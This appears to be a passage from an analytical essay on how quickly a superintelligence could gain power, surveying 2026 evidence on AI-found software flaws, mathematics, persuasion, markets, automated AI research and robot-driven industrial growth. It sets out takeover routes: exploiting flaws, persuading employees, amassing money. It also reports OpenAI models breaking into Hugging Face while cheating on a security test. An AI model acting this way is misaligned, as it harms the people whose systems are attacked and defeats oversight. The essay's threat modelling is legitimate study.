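Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model searched old code in the Firefox browser and found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of them as serious. It fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an earlier Claude model had found fewer than a tenth as many flaws as Mythos in a previous version of the browser, although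 Mozilla had also improved the software that directs the models.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* adds that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mozilla had seen. The flaws probably survived because such researchers are scarce. The Firefox results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of more thinking than of better thinking.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the flaws that appear each month in the main public register. That count quadrupled in the year to October 2026.

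| Month | Serious flaws (high or critical) | All flaws |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1,636 | 3,548 |
| October 2025 | 1,718 | 4,235 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 5,650 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 | 9,757 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 | 17,004 |

Better searching explains only part of the rise. Epoch AI (2026) notes that more people may also be looking. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that growth in the register had already sped up in October 2022. Mozilla also now publishes a separate notice for each flaw of a kind it used to group together (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Still, the increase was larger than professional forecasters expected. In mid-2026 one team raised its forecast for the year to roughly 66,000 flaws, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), and Epoch's monthly totals together passed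 that number in September.

Anthropic has also searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%.

That rate includes flaws that other people had already reported and flaws that the developers don't think worth fixing. Some developers are much less impressed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings of the same flaws and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them serious, while the software's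 maintainers rated 51.3% serious. But even if half of all the candidates were worthless, about 19,000 real flaws would remain.

### How fast the repairs followed

Finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to developers by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, up from 421 in early September. At that pace, the developers would need more than three years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true pace may be higher, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Several developers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

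Mozilla kept up because more than 100 people contributed code. By November its Firefox team was devoting 27% of its engineering effort to security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). A superintelligence could presumably write the repairs as well as find the flaws, but someone would still have to test the repairs and persuade millions of users to install them.

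Attackers have so far used few of the security flaws that AI has found. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 such flaws traced in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. But attacks are speeding up. *Week in review* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes at least one criminal operation in which AI turns a newly published patch into a working attack without human help. Publishing a patch can therefore put people who are slow to install it in more danger.

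The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos could use flaws as well as find them. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Epoch AI reports that in a real attack in July, OpenAI's models used at least three previously unknown flaws to break into the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test.

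### Whether the flaws run out

Mozilla argues that the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and that developers can now find them all. The number is finite for a program that does not change, but the evidence so far suggests that it is large, and that when one search stops finding flaws, a better one might still find more. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing software, had fixed everything that an earlier AI search found. He recalls in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that Anthropic's scanner then sent him 372 more reports, and that he spotted no false alarms among them. Programmers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws.

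Developers can remove many openings at once. After outside researchers repeatedly escaped Firefox's protections by a similar route, Mozilla changed the design to close the whole route. Mozilla later saw in its logs that AI models had tried that route many times and failed. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which rules out every flaw that would violate the specification. This is expensive, but AI should make it cheaper.

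Rivals also find the same flaws more often than RAND's figures would suggest. In August 2026 the security company Calif found two severe flaws in PHP, a language that runs about 70% of websites, and a second company found them independently within days, according to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026). Researchers had noted this type of flaw decades earlier, but Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that they had thought it too difficult to exploit. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts about 1,650 duplicates (22%) among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, though some of these may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

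A high overlap could mean that fewer flaws remain than RAND's data implied, or that everyone is searching with similar models, which find similar flaws. In the second case, the weaker systems in Christiano's objection would leave many flaws for a superintelligence that thought differently to find.

A software flaw can give an attacker control of whatever the computer controls, such as a website, a bank account or the switches in a power station. A single flaw is often not enough, because browsers and networks have several layers of protection. An AI that got through them could steal money and computing power, or shut down services that people depend on, but it could not obtain kinds of machines that don't exist yet this way.

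### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. The best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures aren't quite comparable, but the corrections can't account for so large a rise.

These problems measure ability, but not how much new mathematics was within easy reach, because the people who set them already knew the answers. The questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are a better test of that, since many remain unsolved. Epoch AI gave AI systems a fixed budget to attack 68 Erdős problems, and the systems solved two. That success rate is low for a searcher who cares about one particular problem, but quite good for one who doesn't mind which problems get solved, because a budget a hundred times larger could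 cover thousands of problems.

Some problems listed as unsolved already have solutions in the literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that he had marked them as open because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. This was useful, and it resembles Swanson's work on fish oil, but it required no new mathematics.

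In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If a proof passes, an error in the argument is very unlikely. People must still confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the title, and judge whether the result is new and whether anyone needs it. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Human referees often take months over a difficult paper, so when a model writes hundreds at once, human checking becomes the bottleneck, much as it did with software flaws.

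Every proof in mathematics raises further questions, so there will always be more theorems to prove, but the easy improvements to a particular method may run out. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, about 2% fewer than the 49 that the best method of this general kind had needed since 1969.

Most theorems give their discoverer no power. The main exception is cryptography. Much of the encryption that protects banks and governments relies on the difficulty of certain problems, such as factoring very large numbers. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard for ordinary computers. If a superintelligence found a fast method and kept it secret, it could read a great deal of private traffic and forge digital signatures. It might instead find that no fast method exists. Faster algorithms could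 also help AI research, which depends on an enormous amount of matrix multiplication.

### Persuasion

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are the stronger evidence, because people can tell a researcher they have changed their mind without acting on it. But the ratio alone doesn't show how easy people are to persuade. If canvassers persuaded 2 people in 100 to give and the AI persuaded 6, 94 would still have refused the AI.

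Earlier experiments suggest that making a model larger adds less and less to its persuasiveness. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models write short messages about American political issues and showed them to about 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. A second study that year put 19 models into conversation with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in model size moved opinions by only about 1.6 more points on a 100-point scale. If that continued, a model a thousand times larger would move opinions by less than five additional points.

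This doesn't establish a ceiling on persuasion. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a bigger gain than a large increase in scale produced. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were false. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026. None of the experiments tested an AI that had known someone for years, or one that could offer them a job.

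Moving an opinion is also different from controlling an institution. Suppose that an AI has an 80% chance of persuading any given member of a committee. If ten members must all agree, and each decides independently, its chance of success is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Now suppose that any one of 500 employees could let the AI into a building, and that it has only a 1% chance with each. Its chance of getting in is

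1 − 0.99^500,

which is over 99%. An institution is therefore much easier to rob than to run. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with what appeared to be his colleagues. The criminals had faked them all. They got the money because the firm had authorized one person to send it, but they didn't gain control of Arup.

The arithmetic leaves out the influence committee members have on one another, which makes committees look harder to persuade than they are. An AI that persuaded the right three members of a committee of ten might not need to persuade the other seven. Dictators have taken over governments by placing allies in a few important posts. That has usually taken years, though, and an AI might have trouble speeding it up, because people need time to get promoted and to learn whom to trust.

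Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The effects of political persuasion may also partly cancel out if both parties use it. The experiments can't show this, because each participant heard from one persuader at a time. People might also learn to distrust messages from strangers, which would leave fewer people who are easy to persuade. Unlike a mathematical proof, persuasion can get an AI physical help from people. Someone who believes an AI, or simply accepts its money, can sign a lease or carry a package.

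### Markets

Yudkowsky's example of a share that traders know to be too cheap explains why obvious bargains disappear. Bargains that take research to find also disappear, but more slowly. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academics had published for predicting share returns. In the years after each study's data ended, the patterns earned 26% less than the study had found, and after publication they earned 58% less. Some of the decline probably came from patterns that had never been real, and much of the rest from traders acting on the papers.

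Even a secret bargain shrinks as its owner uses it, because buying pushes the price up. Traders often estimate the cost of a large order, as a share of its value, as roughly

σ × √(Q/V),

where σ is how much the price typically moves in a day, Q is the size of the order and V is the value of the shares that change hands in a day. Suppose a trader knows that a share is underpriced by a fraction e. The trader's profit is

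Q × (e − σ√(Q/V)),

and it is largest when Q = (4/9)(e/σ)²V. Take a share with $100 million of daily trading and a typical daily movement of 2%, and let the trader know that it is 1% too cheap. The best order is about $11 million, and it earns about $37,000. Having a billion dollars available wouldn't help, because a bigger order would earn less.

Better predictions help a lot more. In this formula the highest possible profit grows with the cube of e, so a trader whose predictions were twice as valuable could earn eight times as much. This is one of the few places in the debate where simple arithmetic gives increasing returns to intelligence. The returns can't keep increasing for long, though, because the better trader's ideal order would already be 44% of a day's trading. At that size the formula becomes unreliable and other traders notice that someone has better information.

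The most successful known fund, the mathematician Jim Simons's Medallion fund, fits this picture. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), it earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. That is good evidence that markets contained large opportunities for decades that almost nobody else could find. But $1 billion growing at that rate for 30 years would become about $4 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. The managers kept the fund at around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because larger trades would have moved prices against them.

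Public tests of AI traders have been too small to show much. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. After about two weeks, two had made money and four had lost money. Luck could easily produce that result, and newer models have replaced all six.

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence, since they score many predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for its best human forecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, and its trend line projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Trading on the forecasts of a model that matched the best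 humans wouldn't necessarily be very profitable, because market prices already include what good forecasters know. If several companies had equally good models, they would also compete away one another's profits.

Money is easier to turn into power in the physical world than a theorem is. An AI with $10 billion could rent computers, hire thousands of people or buy a company that already owned factories, if it had someone to sign the contracts and no regulator froze its accounts. A new chip factory would still take years to build.

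## Whether AI research itself has to wait

AI companies can start research with the chips they have, without waiting for a new chip factory. Their experiments run on computers, but each experiment occupies scarce, expensive chips, and training a leading model takes about three months.

This makes AI research a useful test case. If a huge AI workforce couldn't speed up research that happens on computers, it would probably struggle even more with developing drugs or aircraft. Success would be weaker evidence about those fields, because better code doesn't make cells divide faster.

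### When effort grows and chips don't

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. The elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory would then increase its computing power per researcher to get the same results as cheaply as possible. An elasticity of zero means that the laboratory can't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power.

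Now suppose that AI multiplies research effort by 100 while the number of chips stays the same, and that the two inputs start out equally important. If the elasticity is 2, the kind of average that Benjamin Jones uses makes research

((√100 + √1) / 2)² ≈ 30

times faster. An elasticity of 1/2 is the same as θ = −1 in his model, so research goes only about twice as fast, even with unlimited effort. The dividing line is 1. Above it, extra effort keeps helping however few chips there are, and below it the chips set a ceiling.

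### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. Whitfill and Wu looked at how the companies responded, using the equation

ln(computing power per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power) + a constant,

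where σ is the elasticity. The companies bought so much more computing power per employee that σ came out at about 2.6. That suggests effort and chips can replace each other easily.

But the companies were also training ever larger models. If researchers can only learn whether an idea works by trying it on something close to the largest model, a useful experiment can become more expensive even as each calculation gets cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.1. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

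The data are too poor to show which version is right. They cover 27 company-years, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct record of the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the true ratio was the same every year. If it was, assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter.

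The first estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu say their results were similar in every check they tried, but a different way of calculating chip prices lowered the estimate from 2.6 to 0.89, across the dividing line.

With an elasticity below 1, their model allows an intelligence explosion from software alone only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without any help from AI, which they consider implausible. An elasticity below 1 would still allow some speed-up, such as the doubling in the example above.

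### Getting more from each experiment

AI companies usually test an idea by training several small models, seeing how performance changes with size, and extrapolating to a full-size model. If experiments a thousandth of the size were equally informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. This is the most common reply to the argument about chips, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change whether an explosion is possible, because the small experiments would still have to grow along with the largest models. AI would need to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that its experiments could keep shrinking relative to those models.

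Some ideas also show little benefit in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one set of estimates in which better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. This difference may come from how the algorithms work, or it may only reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies that planned to build large models wanted ideas that suited large models.

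Better algorithms also save computing power. If a discovery halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But it gains no extra experiments if it spends the saving on a more capable model and then needs to test every idea at the new level, so Whitfill and Wu don't count the saving in their second version.

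A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this by giving eight AI research problems to 20 AI models and 24 human experts. Each model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI system wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The experiments ran one after another, so using less chip time meant less waiting.

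This is close to the comparison between weaker and stronger systems that could settle whether thinking can replace tests, and it favours Yudkowsky and Soares on small problems in AI research. The advantage in chip time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. New models are getting quicker at reaching results that people can also reach, but their ability to surpass those results is improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a truly new component, but they found none in the human solutions either.

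They also tested whether models could skip experiments by predicting the results. The models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments and guessed the scores. The best guesses have closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

All these problems fit on one chip, and scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes. A company deciding how to spend three months of training time gets much slower feedback.

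More powerful chips do little to improve research when the experiments are badly designed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that repeating AI-run studies on more powerful chips brought no consistent improvement. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Those systems were limited by their experiment design. As AI gets better at design, it will be able to use more chips well, so a shortage of them may matter more than it does now.

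### Whether faster research would feed on itself

Better algorithms let AI run on less compute, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can then look for better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Researchers use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round requires, and slows when r is below 1.

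Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The group, which includes scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated, r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way. At that pace, a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

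At that speed, research would advance as much during a three-month training run as it now does in about two and a half years, and the finished model would include none of those advances. A company could use better algorithms to reach the same ability with a shorter run, or keep improving one model after its main training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and how much it gets done per chip on those tasks. If AI can do only some tasks, people become the bottleneck on the others. If it can do every task but doesn't get more done per chip, the chips support only a fixed number of AI researchers. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for six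 uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49% of them.

That figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the speed of efficiency improvements, and Tadepalli stresses that it isn't the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of speeds and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, many of the simulated explosions wouldn't happen.

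Software must stop improving eventually. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10^12, a little below Davidson and colleagues' figure. It starts from the roughly 10^24 calculations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, and assumes that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 calculations. If the model's calculations are about as useful as the brain's, software as efficient as a brain would reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude.

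The brain is probably far from the best possible learner, since people spend little of their lives studying and evolution searched blindly. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to account for this, for a total of 9 to 15. Nobody knows whether a chip's calculation is as useful as a brain's, so even this range may be too narrow.

One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use has software efficiency tripling every year. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude of improvement would take about 25 years. At ten times that pace, it would take two and a half. The physical limit therefore probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its first year, although a shortage of chips might, or new ideas becoming harder to find.

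### The Goodhart singularity

Even very fast AI research might produce a system that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at everything else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) predicts something like this. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Reed argues that AI becomes good at whatever it can practise. It can practise programming, because the internet is full of working code. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, and learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Learning more from each example would not help an AI with these jobs, because there are no examples.

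Reed doesn't think simulation can replace real-world testing. An AI that wanted its successor to run restaurants well could write a restaurant test and train the successor to pass it, but it could only find out whether the restaurants were any good by opening some. Some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows what customers will choose until they have the choice. Reed concludes that AI will become generally superintelligent only through slow and expensive use across the economy.

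One of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments gives this some support. When they hid how they would score solutions to four of their problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. The models wrote their own tests instead, and the newer model often built them from public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data looked like.

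One objection is that people also start jobs they have never practised, and learn as they go. An isolated AI might invent a way of learning so good that it could pick up any job within days. Reed replies that the AI couldn't tell which way of learning was best without trying them on a wide variety of real problems. This seems too strong. Our ability to learn evolved before there were aircraft, yet people can learn to fly them. An AI company could also compare ways of learning on games, software, mathematics and centuries of written records. The resulting AI would still need some practice at each job, but thousands of copies could practise in different places and share what they learned.

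AI companies have customers who use their systems for real work every day, and some of those customers will share data. Reed also accepts that a company could build its own factories and record its workers with cameras and motion sensors, but thinks this would be slow and expensive enough to limit the speed of an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Those gains would probably come in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and they would be enough for many of the openings in software. Reed's argument is therefore a better reason to expect AI to be slow to master restaurants than to expect it to be slow to become dangerous.

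### What AI did for AI research in 2026

Most of the evidence about automated AI research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic asks its models to make some training code run faster, and reports that they made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. This is an impressive gain on a task where the AI can time every attempt. It doesn't mean Anthropic could speed up its own training 52-fold, because its engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste. As Cunningham and colleagues note, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

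Anthropic also reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it did the work with only high-level human supervision. The share in March was 1%, according to Chan and colleagues. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

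If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with much of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's outside estimate was about 1.9 times.

Outsiders have also tested whether AI can carry out a whole study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two studies are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that judgement was a bigger problem than programming.

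Cunningham and colleagues used the companies' figures to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain itself without more people or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their data, making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. Progress would sustain itself only if those points also made research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

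Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when Claude's benefit to productivity was close to zero, so the fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

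They also think it is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless the company adds chips fast enough, running those programmers will leave fewer chips for the experiments they write.

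## Robot factories and molecular nanotechnology

A laboratory that runs short of chips has to wait for more chips to be built, along with the power stations to run them. The wait depends on how quickly factories can produce more factories. Robots might speed this up a great deal using technology that mostly exists already. A superintelligence might also try to skip most of the building by inventing a much faster technology, and optimists usually cite molecular nanotechnology as the example.

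### How fast factories could copy themselves

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output caused by automated factories and robots building more of themselves. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to calculate how fast it would be in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI can do the mental work people do, and can therefore control robots well enough to replace manual workers too. He assumes no other new technology and no superintelligence.

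His method uses input-output tables, which are government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

Imagine an economy with only two industries, machines and steel, in which robots do all the work for free. To make $100 of machines a year, the machine factories use up $40 of steel and need $75 of machines on their floors. The steel mills need $1.25 of machines for every $1 of steel they make in a year, so making that $40 of steel takes $50 of machines. The economy therefore owns $125 of machines and makes another $100 every year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, replacing them takes $12.50. The remaining $87.50 can equip new factories and mills, adding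 70% to the machines the economy started with.

The same calculation works as a pair of equations. If M and S are the yearly output of machines and steel, and g is the growth rate, then

S = 0.4M

M = (g + 0.1) × (0.75M + 1.25S).

Substituting the first into the second gives g = 1/1.25 − 0.1 = 0.7. An economy that grows continuously at rate g doubles in about 0.69/g years, so this one doubles in about a year.

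It grows this fast only if the factories get three new machines for every two that go to the mills. With any other split, one industry would soon have to wait for the other. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the best split and the resulting growth rate for any number of industries. The American tables cover 402 industries, and Binder could use 398 of them.

Real economies grow much more slowly because a new factory is useless without workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If people in the two-industry economy consumed half of the $87.50, the economy would take two years to double.

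Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds the complications one at a time. He prices a robot body at $30,000, so one that replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The table converts his growth rates into years per doubling, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
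|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Waiting for buildings and equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of robots and computing makes surprisingly little difference to these figures. If both cost ten times as much, factories running day and night would still double the economy in a year and a half, before accounting for the complications in the table's later rows. Energy matters more. Oil would run short after about two doublings, and Binder calculates that an economy running entirely on solar or nuclear electricity would take about a year and a half to double, even before construction delays. The table includes a smaller slowdown from energy than this, so its middle rows are probably too fast for an economy that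 stops burning fossil fuels.

These speeds also apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's does not. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output, but it would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change. Machine-building could double within months because it starts so small, but electricity can't double in the first two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity to take about four years and the next about two. Breaking up offices and shops for parts would save a few months at most.

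The time needed to double the economy's output depends only weakly on the starting investment. In a simplified version of the model, putting 13% of output into automated industry each year would double total output in about five years. Putting in only 0.1% would double it in about twelve, because the automated part would spend most of that time doubling by itself.

### Why waiting matters more as growth speeds up

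Binder thinks an automated economy could beat these figures without new science, by choosing different methods. American industry could have copied itself more than twice as fast in 1947 as in 2017 if labour had been free. The old steel mills employed more people but needed less machinery for each ton of steel, and an economy with cheap robots would return to that approach. It could also do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

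At that speed, construction delays become a serious obstacle. Suppose factories would grow at rate k if every new machine worked at once, but each one takes τ years to install. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ).

With k = 2 and no delay, output doubles every four months. A six-month delay stretches this to seven months. Doubling k would then cut the doubling time only to five months, so making the factories twice as productive would make output grow just 1.5 times as fast. Growth has no fixed ceiling here, unlike in the shopping trip example, but each further improvement in the machines adds less to growth unless the delay is also shortened.

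### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a first stage, before the robots arrive, in which AI directs human workers. The workers might wear phones or cameras so that AI can watch what they do and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI could double each worker's productivity and run firms three times as well, and that the number of manual workers could double as office staff lose their jobs. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which they round down to about 10. In the forum version, *The industrial explosion*, they think this could happen within a few years.

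A tenfold increase in output looks too high. Binder reports that a factory at the 90th percentile of a typical American industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps. Ten times the output would also take far more steel and electricity, and in his model the electricity supply can't double in two years.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. To estimate how fast the robots could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value American manufacturers add in a year with the physical capital those manufacturers use. They give these figures as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but both must be trillions. A single advanced chip factory can cost more than $5.4 billion, and all the private equipment and buildings of American industry are worth about $27 trillion, according to the data in Binder's series.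 The error doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 shows that the capital takes about two years to produce its own value, and therefore to copy itself.

They think that running factories at night and managing them better would shorten this to a year or less. A second calculation, based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself, also gives roughly a year after they allow for the cost of building new factories. But their appendix ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years". The rough agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because they thank him for suggesting the first method.

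### Hands, data and other obstacles

All these estimates assume that robots can do what workers do. Binder argues that the hardware is nearly good enough already. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for decades, and operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. People have farmed and welded with artificial hands that were just two hooks worked by a cable. He reasons that if a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, an equally capable AI could too.

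The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much less confident. He pointed out in September 2025 that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while most companies were training their robots mainly on video, which doesn't record touch. Binder's welder with a hook shows that people can manage without much feeling in the hand, but the welder had spent a lifetime learning how objects behave.

Robots have far less experience to learn from than language models do. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That November the company Generalist AI reported that it had collected 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects, which is about 31 years. The gap would close quickly once robots were common, since 100,000 robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of experience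 in one year. Until then, someone has to pay for robots whose work doesn't yet cover their cost. Practice in simulation can supply some of the missing experience, and a superintelligence would presumably need less experience to learn the same skills.

Durability is harder to establish by reasoning alone. To find out whether a new finger joint lasts 10,000 hours, an engineer must run it for 14 months or find a reliable early sign of wear. Binder's answer would change little if his robot cost ten times as much, but a robot that broke down every few weeks would also need other robots to repair it.

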